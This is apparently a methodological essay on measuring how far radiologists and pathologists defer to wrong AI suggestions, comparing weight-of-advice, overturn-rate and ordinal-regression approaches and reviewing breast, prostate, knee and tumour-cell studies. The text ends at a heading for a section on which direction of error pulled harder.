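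Dividing the shift by the distance to the suggestion does not remove the effect of distance. Yaniv found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. On BI-RADS, a wrong suggestion can be up to three categories above a reading of 2 but only one below it. A study that starts from such readings could therefore find a lower average weight for false alarms just because they were further away.

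*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) presents the ratio as a measure for numerical estimates, in contrast to choices among categories. BI-RADS falls in between because its categories are ordered but few. If the suggestion is three categories away, a reader who stays put or moves toward it without passing it can have a weight of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If it is two away, the only partial weight is 1/2, and if it is one away, no partial weight is possible.

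This limits any experiment whose suggestions are wrong by one category. When the correct answer is 3 and the AI says 4, a radiologist whose unaided reading is 3 can keep it or adopt the AI's. The radiologist's suspicion may have risen halfway to the next category, but the recorded weight will still be 0 or 1. In one arm of the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes, radiologists followed such suggestions in 61 of 180 cases. That rate counts only complete adoption.

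Partial movement becomes possible if the unaided reading was wrong in the opposite direction from the AI's suggestion, but the movement can then correct the radiologist's error. If the correct answer is 3, a radiologist who would have answered 2 can move halfway toward the AI's wrong 4 and answer 3. To measure partial movement toward a suggestion one category away, researchers need a finer scale. They could use the subdivisions of category 4, or ask the radiologist for a probability of cancer as well as a category.

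### Equal weights and unequal consequences

Even where partial movement is possible, the same weight can have different clinical effects. Suppose a radiologist would rate a mammogram 2, sees a wrong 5, and answers 3. A colleague would rate another mammogram 5, sees a wrong 2, and answers 4. Their weights are equal:

(3 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 1/3

(4 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 1/3

Both radiologists moved their readings one category toward the AI's suggestion, but only the false alarm changed the patient's care. It raised a reading from 2 to 3, so that patient comes back in six months instead of returning to routine screening. The other reading fell from 5 to 4, and that patient has a biopsy either way.

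Moving both examples down one category reverses the result, as the last two rows of this table show, so partial deference to false alarms does not always have a larger effect.

| Unaided reading and AI suggestion | Weight 0 | Weight 1/3 | Weight 2/3 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, AI suggests 5 | 2: routine screening | 3: follow-up | 4: biopsy | 5: biopsy |
| 5, AI suggests 2 | 5: biopsy | 4: biopsy | 3: follow-up | 2: routine screening |
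| 1, AI suggests 4 | 1: routine screening | 2: routine screening | 3: follow-up | 4: biopsy |
| 4, AI suggests 1 | 4: biopsy | 3: follow-up | 2: routine screening | 1: routine screening |

A radiologist who starts at 1 and moves a third of the way up still recommends routine screening, while one who starts at 4 and moves a third of the way down has cancelled a biopsy. A study therefore needs to report both weights and changes in management plans. If researchers counted only changed plans, they could find an asymmetry in either direction, depending on the starting categories, even if every radiologist had a weight of 1/3. If they reported only weights, they would miss that some of these movements affected patients and others didn't.

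The weights are equal only because the calculation treats the category numbers as ordinary numbers, with the same distance between 2 and 3 as between 4 and 5. The risks behind the categories are not evenly spaced. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) uses 1% as an illustrative cancer risk for category 3. If one adds, purely for illustration, 0.1% for category 2, 30% for category 4 and 97% for category 5, the same two movements have these weights:

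| Scale used for the calculation | From 2 to 3, AI suggests 5 | From 5 to 4, AI suggests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Category number | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of cancer | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Measured in probability, the radiologist who yielded to the false alarm hardly moved, while the one who yielded to false reassurance moved more than two thirds of the way. In log odds, where equally strong evidence produces equal movement, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. Assuming different risks would change the weights. The true movement could be almost anything, since a drop from 5 to 4 might reflect a fall in the radiologist's estimate from 96% to 94%, or from 96% to 3%.

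Replacing each category with a typical risk doesn't solve the problem, because a BI-RADS category is more than a range of probabilities. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* illustrates this with a lesion that is 70% likely to belong in category 3. If it otherwise belongs in 4A, and the risks are taken as 1% for category 3 and, for illustration, 6% for 4A, its overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. This exceeds the 2% ceiling for category 3, but it doesn't justify calling the lesion 4A, because the category is a radiologist's assessment of what the image shows.

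Some facts about a reading depend only on the order of the categories, not on the spacing between them. These include whether the clinician moved toward the suggestion or away from it, whether the clinician reached or passed it, and whether the change crossed a boundary between management plans.

### Where the ratio fails

The weight of advice is calculated by dividing by the distance between the suggestion and the unaided reading. When the two are equal, that distance is zero and the weight is undefined. This is rare with estimates from 0 to 100 but common on a five-category scale. The usual remedy is to drop those cases, including every case in which the AI and the radiologist independently made the same mistake. In these, the AI can't move the radiologist's reading but may make the mistake harder to correct. The residents who grew more confident because they trusted the AI show how a suggestion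 could affect a reader without changing the category.

A short distance also makes the ratio unstable. A radiologist at 3 who sees a suggested 4 and answers 2 has a weight of −1. If the answer is 5, the weight is 2. The same one- or two-category change would produce a weight much closer to 0 if the suggestion were further away. Researchers commonly clip values outside the range, recording anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can distort the mean.

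An alternative they describe keeps every value between 0 and 1 by using absolute distances:

normalised weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The normalised weight equals the ordinary weight when a reader's final answer lies between the initial answer and the advice. Otherwise the two differ, because the normalised weight uses absolute distances, which ignore direction. A radiologist who moves from 3 to 2 after the AI suggests 4 has a normalised weight of 1 / (2 + 1) = 1/3, the same as one who moved a third of the way toward the AI. If the AI agrees with the initial reading and the radiologist changes it anyway, the normalised weight is always 1/2. The index is therefore a poor choice for studying directional asymmetry, because it records movement away from the advice as deference.

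Clipping and absolute distances distort the measurement most when the unaided and aided readings come from separate sessions. People rarely give identical answers to the same image weeks apart, so part of any change would have occurred without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for example, six weeks separated the two readings of each mammogram. Small differences are likely in the finer categories. In the breast ultrasound study, radiologists often rated lesions with a reference grade of 4A as 3 or 4B, and a change between 3 and 4A is enough to add or cancel a biopsy.

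Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then views the image again two weeks later with an AI suggestion of 60%. The pathologist ignores the suggestion but is equally likely to say 35% or 45% the second time.

| Index | If the second answer is 35% | If the second answer is 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of advice, clipped | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
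| Normalised weight | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The ordinary weight gives the right average because movements away from the AI cancel those toward it. The other two indices show deference even for a pathologist who ignored the AI. Less consistent readers would appear more deferential on both, even if the AI influenced none of them.

Even the ordinary weight fails at the ends of an ordinal scale. Suppose the radiologist at 2 who is told 5 and the one at 5 who is told 2 both ignore the AI. On rereading, each has a 10% chance of drifting one category in each direction the scale allows. From 2, upward and downward drift cancel on average. From 5, the reading can only drift down, toward the AI's suggestion, which gives an average weight of about 0.03. This difference is small, but it would look like greater deference to false reassurance even though neither radiologist deferred to the AI. It would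 be larger in a less consistent group of readers.

The best way to distinguish the AI's influence from ordinary drift in the answers is to have a comparison group read the images twice without AI. A second-reader design, in which radiologists see the AI's suggestion right after giving their own answer, also avoids the weeks between readings, but having committed to an answer may make them more reluctant to change it.

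### Regression and overturned answers

Regression offers a way around the division. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice gives

final = (1 − weight) × initial + weight × advice

A researcher can use regression to estimate how strongly the final answers from many readings follow the initial answers and the AI's suggestions. The coefficient on the suggestions then serves as the weight. The analysis can include cases in which the AI agreed with the initial answer, and no single case can produce a huge value because the initial answer and the suggestion were only slightly apart. Rosbach and colleagues consider regression generally preferable but warn that the two coefficients become hard to interpret when the person and the adviser draw on the same information.

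A simpler measure is the overturn rate, the share of readings in which a wrong suggestion changes a correct answer to a wrong one. It ignores distance, so it requires no assumption about the spacing of the scale, only a definition of a correct answer. It relates directly to harm, but it misses movement that stops short of the cut-off between correct and wrong answers.

Studies often report the net change in accuracy instead of the overturn rate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. Each figure is the share of answers that became right minus the share that became wrong. A fall of about 5 points could mean that participants changed 5% of their answers from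 right to wrong and corrected none, or that they changed 10% from right to wrong and corrected 5%.

### Tumour cell estimates by 28 experts

Rosbach and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same readings. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first made their estimates without AI, then repeated them at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images.

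The AI was a working model that detected and classified cells, so its errors were real rather than invented by the researchers. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The display also explained the prediction by highlighting the cells the AI had detected and showing examples.

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before genetic testing, because too few can give a misleading result. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided readings, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these readings and made a correct answer wrong in the other 38.

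Those 38 readings, out of 560, give the study's overturn rate of 7%. This is close to the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields, but the denominator makes it look reassuringly low. The 560 readings include all those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and a wrong suggestion could not have overturned a correct answer in any of these. Measuring how readily experts give way to a wrong suggestion requires the number of readings in which the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, there would have been at most 140 such readings, and the 38 overturned answers would be at least 27% of them.

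The experts' estimates were still more accurate on average with the AI than without it. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But more of their switches to the AI's side of the threshold were harmful than helpful. An AI can bring most estimates closer to the truth while moving a few that are near the threshold to the wrong side, so neither average error nor a count of decisions can substitute for the other.

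For partial movement, the researchers reported a mean normalised weight of 0.51 and fitted the regression. They repeated the regression for readings with and without the time limit, and for readings in which the AI's prediction was closer to or further from the truth than the expert's first estimate.

| Readings | Coefficient on expert's first estimate | Coefficient on AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
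| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The first two coefficients add up to 0.99, close to the 1 expected if the final answer were a weighted average of the two estimates. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first judgment. They also conclude that the experts could not fully disregard poor advice, since the AI's coefficient was still 0.30 when the AI was less accurate than the expert.

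These coefficients probably overstate the AI's influence. If the experts had ignored the AI and estimated each image twice, their second estimates would still have resembled the AI's predictions, because both follow the true percentage. If the experts' two estimates and the AI's prediction had independent errors of the same size, small compared with the differences between images, the regression would give coefficients of about 0.5 each, even with no deference to the AI. But a pathologist who misjudges an image once is likely to misjudge it the same way again, which would raise the coefficient on the first estimate and lower the one on the AI's prediction. The size of this shift is unknown because no group repeated the task without AI.

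The comparisons within the table have the same weakness. When researchers select readings in which the AI was closer to the truth, any expert who aims at the truth the second time will tend to give an estimate nearer to the AI's. A ten-second limit makes the first estimate less accurate, so it predicts the second less well. The regression can then give more weight to the AI's prediction even if experts trust it no more than before. The fall in average error does suggest that the AI had some influence, although practice on the same images may have contributed.

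The researchers also found that experts' normalised weights fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. They suggest that experience makes pathologists more critical of outside advice. But if experienced pathologists are more consistent from one session to the next, their normalised weights would be lower even if they deferred to advice as much as their less experienced colleagues.

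None of these results shows a directional asymmetry. The researchers balanced the AI's overestimates and underestimates across the two sets of images, but they did not report the experts' responses to overestimates and underestimates separately. The two directions also would not correspond neatly to false alarm and false reassurance. An overestimate can lead a laboratory to test a sample that contains too little tumour DNA, and the test may then miss a mutation that is present, creating false confidence in a negative genetic result. Rosbach and colleagues consider the consequences of an underestimate generally less severe.

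### Adapting the method to ordinal grades

The percentage scale made this analysis easier than it would be for BI-RADS. Ten percentage points represent the same share of cells anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to average distances and use them in an ordinary regression. With BI-RADS categories, the same regression would assume that a step from 2 to 3 equals a step from 4 to 5. BI-RADS data would instead need an ordinal regression, which uses the order of the categories without assuming equal steps.

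With five categories, the radiologist and the AI would also start from the same answer far more often, and the researchers would need to report those cases separately. Rosbach and colleagues excluded readings from the normalised weight only when the first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate were all identical, which left 549 of the 560 readings for their analysis of experience and confidence.

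The overturn rate is easier to adapt to BI-RADS, but BI-RADS has two management boundaries, whereas the tumour cell study had one. A wrong suggestion can move a reading up or down across either boundary, between categories 2 and 3 or between 3 and 4. Each of these four changes needs its own rate, calculated by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of readings in which the radiologist was initially on the correct side of that boundary and the AI was on the wrong side. A single rate would give an extra mammogram in six months the same weight as a missed biopsy in a woman with cancer.

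## Comparing the two directions fairly

If radiologists follow 40% of false alarms in one study and 20% of false reassurances in another, the gap could come from the radiologists, the software or the images, because all three differ between the studies. A valid comparison has to test both directions in one study, with the same readers. Even then, the false alarms may be further from the truth than the false reassurances, or they may fall on harder images.

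### Matching the suggestions and the images

Researchers can match both distance and difficulty by testing both directions on the same image. For the category 3 mass in the opening example, they could show a suggestion of category 2 to a randomly chosen half of the radiologists and a suggestion of category 4 to the other half. Both suggestions are one category from the truth, and neither group has a harder image.

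The same image can be tested with AI errors in both directions only if its correct grade is not at either end of the scale. An image whose correct grade is 1 can receive only false alarms, and one whose correct grade is 5 can receive only false reassurance. If the software gives only yes-or-no answers, every healthy image is limited to false alarms and every diseased image to false reassurance. Researchers then have to compare healthy and diseased images of similar difficulty, judged for example by how often unaided readers get them wrong.

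Some grades on a scale are much harder to assign than others. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) had six readers grade scans from 100 patients on PI-RADS, the five-category prostate counterpart of BI-RADS. Without AI, the readers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for category 2, 0.19 for category 3, 0.47 for category 4 and 0.74 for category 5. Readers who are unsure of a grade have less reason to resist a wrong suggestion. If an experiment put its false alarms on category 2 scans and its false reassurances on category 4 scans, readers would probably defer more to the false reassurances even if they trusted both equally.

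Raw counts of changed grades can also mislead. After Ponsiglione and colleagues' readers saw the AI output, they lowered 15 suspicious scores and raised 8 scores of 2. Ten of the 15 reductions were in patients without clinically significant cancer, so the totals alone don't establish a preference for reassurance. The potentially harmful changes were 5 reductions in patients who had such cancer and 7 increases in patients who did not. Patients without it outnumbered those with it by 74 to 26, so there were almost three times as many chances to raise a score wrongly as to lower one wrongly. Per reading, harmful reductions were about twice as common as harmful increases (5 of 156 against 7 of 444), but with so few events the difference could easily be due to chance.

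The residents in the study lowered 8 scores and raised 3, but their estimates of the likelihood of cancer, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by about 9% with AI. A researcher could have reported a lean in either direction by choosing one of the two scales.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Grades at the ends of a scale can move in only one direction, which can make radiologists who ignore the AI look biased. Suppose such radiologists reread 100 mammograms that they had graded BI-RADS 1 and 100 that they had graded 4. Without AI suggestions, they would move 10% of the grades up one category and 10% down, except that a 1 cannot go down.

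Now the software wrongly suggests 3 for every mammogram graded 1, and 2 for every mammogram graded 4. Each suggestion is two categories away, and the radiologists ignore all of them.

| | Graded 1, AI suggests 3 | Graded 4, AI suggests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that move toward the AI | 10 | 10 |
| Readings that move away from the AI | 0 | 10 |
| Average movement toward the AI, in categories | 0.10 | 0 |
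| Average movement in the same direction on rereading without AI | 0.10 | 0 |
| Movement due to the AI | 0 | 0 |

A study without the fourth row would wrongly report that radiologists defer to false alarms but not to false reassurance. Counting only the readings that moved toward the AI would hide this asymmetry but wrongly show 10% deference in both directions. A comparison group that rereads the images without AI corrects both errors.

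The same limits can hide real deference. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) points out that items with the lowest possible average rating may still differ in ways the scale can't register. A false alarm could double a radiologist's suspicion of an obviously normal mammogram and leave the grade at 1. False reassurance about an obvious cancer could likewise leave the grade at 5. An experiment that used very clear normal images and less clear cancers would therefore miss more of the deference to false alarms than to false reassurance, and a comparison group would not reveal what was missed.

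### Testing the difference itself

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes both types of error and an unaided baseline. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its output had false-positive and false-negative rates of 44% each, but only the false-positive rate differed significantly from that of clinicians working alone. Many of the false negatives might therefore have occurred even without the AI.

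Finding a significant change in one direction but not the other does not show that the two changes differ, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explained in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Even a large gap between p-values can come from a small difference between effects. These results therefore do not show that the clinicians deferred more to false alarms.

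*It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) works through the case of two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005 and one with p = 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and dismiss the second. The estimates lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. The uncertainty of a difference combines the uncertainty of both estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large as that of either one:

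(2.81 − 1.28) / √2 = 1.1

If these were the effects of false alarms and false reassurances, the difference between them would be only 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.28. The results would be compatible with clinicians deferring equally to both.

The same mistake can also hide a difference. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives an example in which two groups don't differ significantly at either of two tests (p = 0.908 and p = 0.174), although the plotted data suggest that the gap between them changed. Two non-significant results for deference could hide an asymmetry in the same way.

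Researchers often claim that two effects differ without testing the difference directly. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* found this error in 79 articles, half of those in which it could have occurred. The reviewers thought that a proper test would have supported the claimed difference in about a third of those cases. A decade later, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who asked whether a treatment affected the sexes differently had tested the difference directly only 29% of the time. Readers of the AI literature should therefore look for an estimate of the difference between the two directions, with its own confidence interval, before accepting that the directions differ.

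### An ordinal model with two directions

A cumulative logit mixed model can estimate that difference without treating the categories as equally spaced. As *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains, the model assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind each grade, here the radiologist's suspicion. Four cutpoints divide suspicion into the five BI-RADS categories, and the model estimates their positions from the data. A small rise in suspicion changes the grade only if suspicion was already just below a cutpoint.

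For reader i, image j and each cutpoint k from 1 to 4, the model can take this form:

log [P(grade > k) / P(grade ≤ k)] = u × Up − d × Down + readerᵢ + imageⱼ − cutpointₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the reader grades the image above category k. Up is 1 when the AI's suggestion is wrong and too high, and Down is 1 when it is wrong and too low. Both are 0 for unaided readings, which are the baseline. Readings with correct suggestions need their own term unless researchers exclude them.

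The coefficient u measures how strongly false alarms raise grades, and d measures how strongly false reassurances lower them. The minus sign before d makes both coefficients positive when readers defer to the AI. If u is 0.8, a false alarm multiplies the odds of a grade above any given category by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If a radiologist would otherwise have a 20% chance of grading an image above 3, and so sending the patient for biopsy, a false alarm raises that chance to 36%. If d is also 0.8, a false reassurance lowers an 80% chance to 64%.

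The reader term accounts for radiologists who grade everything high or low, and the image term for images that look more or less suspicious to everyone. Both are random effects, meaning that the model treats the readers and images as samples from larger populations. Without them, 20 readings of one deceptive mammogram would count as 20 independent pieces of evidence. The effects are "crossed" because each reader sees many images and many readers see each image. *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (Christensen, 2026) documents software that can fit such models.

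Readers may also differ in how much they defer, so a fuller version of the model gives each reader their own u and d, scattered around the group's averages. Otherwise, a few very deferential radiologists could make the average look more certain than it is. When the aided reading comes immediately after the unaided one, the model must also include a term for each pair of readings, because the two are nearly identical. In the prostate study, the kappa between each reader's unaided and aided readings was above 0.95.

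To test whether the coefficients are equal in size, a researcher refits the model with u and d forced to be the same and compares the two fits, usually with a likelihood-ratio test. If twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84, the p-value is below 0.05. The researcher should also report u − d with a confidence interval, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the directions are equal.

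*AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* shows how wide the uncertainty can be. The researchers used this kind of model to test whether AI changed students' scores differently from pathologists'. For the oestrogen receptor, the difference was 1.40, a fourfold ratio of odds (p = 0.22). A rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from below 0.5 to above 30. The researchers rightly warn against treating the estimate as evidence that the groups converged, but the data don't rule out a large effect either.

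A difference between u and d is a directional asymmetry but not necessarily a bias, because an ideal reader would also respond unequally to an AI whose positive and negative results differ in strength. The model also doesn't correct for unequal distances, so if the false alarms were three categories too high and the false reassurances one category too low, u would probably exceed d for that reason alone.

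### When proportional odds fails

The model has one u for all four cutpoints, so it assumes that a false alarm multiplies the odds of a grade above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4 by the same factor. There is good reason to doubt this proportional-odds assumption when the software displays a category.

Suppose the AI wrongly suggests 4 for a lesion whose reference grade is 3. Radiologists who would have answered 2 or 3 may move up to 4, while those who would have answered 5 may move down. The suggestion then raises the odds of a grade above 3 and lowers the odds of a grade above 4, and a model with a single coefficient averages these two effects. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, describe the extreme case, in which opposite effects at different points on the scale cancel and the model shows no effect. They add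 that averaging unequal effects may matter little if they all point the same way and the only question is whether an effect exists.

A test of asymmetry compares the sizes of u and d, so it is less protected against differences in where the images fall on the scale. Most false alarms occur on images near the bottom, so they mainly show how readily radiologists raise a grade from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. False reassurances occur on images near the top, where the boundaries are those between 3, 4 and 5. If radiologists hesitate to cross the biopsy boundary in either direction, u and d could differ because the experiment tested them at different boundaries.

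Researchers can check the assumption with the Brant test and relax it with a partial proportional-odds model, which estimates a separate u and d at each cutpoint. They can then compare the two directions at the same boundary, such as the one between categories 3 and 4. This model estimates eight coefficients instead of two, so it requires more data, and some boundaries may have too few readings in one direction.

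The problem is common in clinical trials. *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes* reviewed COVID-19 trials and found that two thirds of those using the model had not formally tested its proportional odds assumption. In over half the comparisons, the model's overall odds ratio differed by more than 25% from the odds ratio for survival alone. One likely reason is that categories with more patients have more influence on the overall ratio. In a screening study, that would give great weight to changes between BI-RADS 1 and 2, which make no difference to the patient's care.

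### Wilcoxon tests and management thresholds

Many researchers use simpler methods, such as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two separate groups of readings by ranking them all together. The test doesn't assume equal steps, and Selman and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a proportional-odds model with a single yes-or-no variable. However, it can't include other variables, so it can't separate the effect of a suggestion from the effects of the reader and the image.

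The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for paired readings, such as grades with and without AI. It subtracts one grade from the other and ranks the differences by size. Syiem and Velloso point out that the subtraction assumes equal steps between grades, an assumption many people choose the test to avoid. A move from 1 to 3 would outrank a move from 4 to 3, even though the second cancels a biopsy. In their sample of 94 papers on human-computer interaction, they counted 61 uses of the test on ordinal data.

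Running either test separately for false alarms and false reassurances gives two p-values but doesn't test whether the two directions differ. A researcher could compare the sizes of the shifts in the two directions with the rank-sum test, but that would again mean subtracting categories, and it would treat repeated readings of one image as independent.

The other common simplification is to score each grade only as right or wrong at a management threshold, such as biopsy or no biopsy. Of the 144 trials that Selman and colleagues reviewed, 47 reduced an ordinal outcome to two categories. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the researchers had planned an ordinal mixed model of seven-point ratings, but for ease of interpretation they replaced it in the main analysis with a model of whether clinicians chose a best-rated treatment.

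Counting how often readings cross a threshold shows what happened to patients, which a coefficient on the log-odds scale doesn't. But the count ignores changes that don't cross the threshold, so a study needs more readings to detect the same effect. It can also create an asymmetry if researchers compare percentages. Suppose u and d are both 0.8. False alarms appear on images that radiologists would otherwise send for biopsy 5% of the time, and false reassurances on images that they would otherwise send 70% of the time. The false alarms raise the biopsy rate from 5% to about 10%, and the false reassurances lower it from 70% to 51%. Accuracy falls by about 5 percentage points in one direction and 19 in the other, although the suggestions changed the odds by the same factor.

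A logistic mixed model of the biopsy decision would avoid that error because it also works with odds. Reporting it beside the ordinal model would show whether a difference in deference had affected decisions to biopsy patients.

### Which answer counts as true

All these methods assume that researchers know which suggestions are wrong, and in which direction. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed what can happen when that is uncertain. Their 51 participants were Hungarian school students aged 15 to 18 with no medical training. The study was about labeling training images, which developers sometimes have non-experts do, rather than clinical reading.

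Each student judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, once with AI and once without, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, the student ticked the features they saw, gave a yes-or-no diagnosis and rated their confidence. The screen then showed the AI's answer, a confidence score and a heatmap, and the student gave a final diagnosis.

The images came from a public collection with existing Kellgren-Lawrence grades. Half were grade 0 and half were grades 2 to 4, with the doubtful grade 1 left out. The AI had been trained on labels from the same collection. Baltay and colleagues chose the images so that it would be right on 35, miss disease on eight and raise a false alarm on seven. AI raised the students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002).

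A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in grade 1; the collection had labelled 14 of these healthy and nine diseased. They also graded five knees labelled healthy as 2 or above. On the 27 images that the panel could classify, the students' accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, and the improvement was no longer significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Most of the original gain had come from the 23 doubtful images, where the AI moved students toward the collection's label.

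Baltay and colleagues counted a student's final answer as over-reliance if it agreed with a wrong AI answer. They handled the doubtful images in three ways, and the direction of over-reliance changed each time, although the students' answers stayed the same. The percentages below are their counts divided by the number of wrong AI answers the 51 students saw.

| Doubtful images | Misses by the AI that students accepted | False alarms that students accepted |
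|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 107 of 306 (35%) | None to accept |
| Counted as negative | 107 of 306 (35%) | 247 of 459 (54%) |
| Counted as positive | 533 of 1,020 (52%) | None to accept |

With the doubtful images excluded, every over-reliance event involved students accepting false reassurance. They had no false alarms to accept, because only six healthy knees remained and the AI had classified all six correctly. Counting the doubtful images as negative turned nine of the AI's positive answers into false alarms, which then accounted for 247 of the 354 events. Counting those images as positive removed the false alarms again, and all 533 events involved accepting false reassurance. Baltay and colleagues therefore decline to treat the direction of over-reliance as a finding about behaviour.

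The percentages in the middle row don't make the comparison fair. Students accepted 54% of the false alarms and 35% of the misses, but all the false alarms were on images that the experts found doubtful, and all the misses were on clearer ones. Going by the counts for the doubtful images alone, students agreed with 54% of the AI's positive answers and 60% of its negative ones. Image difficulty may therefore explain much of the gap in the middle row.

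Agreement with a wrong AI answer does not show deference either. On the 27 clearer images, the students changed only 40 answers from right to wrong after seeing the AI's answer. Before seeing it, they had therefore already made at least 67 of the 107 misses that they "accepted".

The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the original labels. Its members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale (kappa of 0.18), and their grades were higher on average than the collection's. Baltay and colleagues claim only that conclusions changed between two expert standards. For three X-rays, the AI's answer and the panel's grade were both "diseased", but the collection's label was "healthy". Switching to the panel's grades therefore changed 101 instances of students accepting a false alarm into instances of correctly following the AI.

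The rate at which schoolchildren accept wrong answers is a poor guide to the rate among radiologists, but the scoring problem would arise with any readers. In breast imaging, the corresponding choice is whether to count BI-RADS 3 as negative or positive. If the panel graded a lesion 4, an AI suggestion of 3 is false reassurance when 3 counts as negative but correct when it counts as positive. Pathology can show whether the woman had cancer, but not always whether the grade was right, because a benign lesion can be correctly graded 4A.

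## Experiments with deliberately wrong grades

Researchers who plant the AI's errors themselves know which suggestions are wrong, by how much and in which direction. Four breast-imaging experiments have done this, showing readers grades or risk estimates that were presented as an AI's and were sometimes deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions misled many readers in all four, but only two experiments reported results for both directions. In those two, readers seemed to defer more to false reassurance than to false alarms, though there were too few cases to rule out chance or a quirk of the images.

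### How often readers followed a wrong grade

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated, as Sánchez notes. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group of radiologists chose the correct category, along with the group's average mammography experience as reported by Diagnostic Imaging.

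| Group | Mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, radiologists with five months' experience did about as well as those with almost 11 years. When it was wrong, the less experienced radiologists graded fewer than three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and even the most experienced group got more than half wrong.

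Part of each fall in accuracy probably reflects help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. If the beginners could grade 55% of mammograms correctly on their own, for example, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 35. The researchers had no unaided readings, so they could not separate the two effects.

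A team including some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in a larger group. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, about two thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each graded both breasts on 15 mammograms through a website, on their own computer. Eight of the 30 suggested grades were wrong. The radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestions, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. They graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

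AuntMinnieEurope describes an experiment in Milan in which Pesapane and colleagues used a real AI and secretly shifted 30% of its suggestions by one category. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of which showed cancer. They read the full set three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with the AI's suggested categories, and finally with those categories plus heatmaps. In the second round, radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before answering. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

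The similarity of those two rates doesn't show that timing makes no difference. A radiologist who saw the AI's category first and gave the same wrong answer might have given it anyway, so 36.1% may overstate deference. The 33.9% probably understates it, because the denominator is all 180 readings, including those in which the radiologist had no correct first answer to abandon. Unaided accuracy on the unaltered examinations was 86.2%. If the same share of first answers was correct here, the radiologists abandoned 61 of about 155 correct answers, or 39%.

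### Which direction pulled harder

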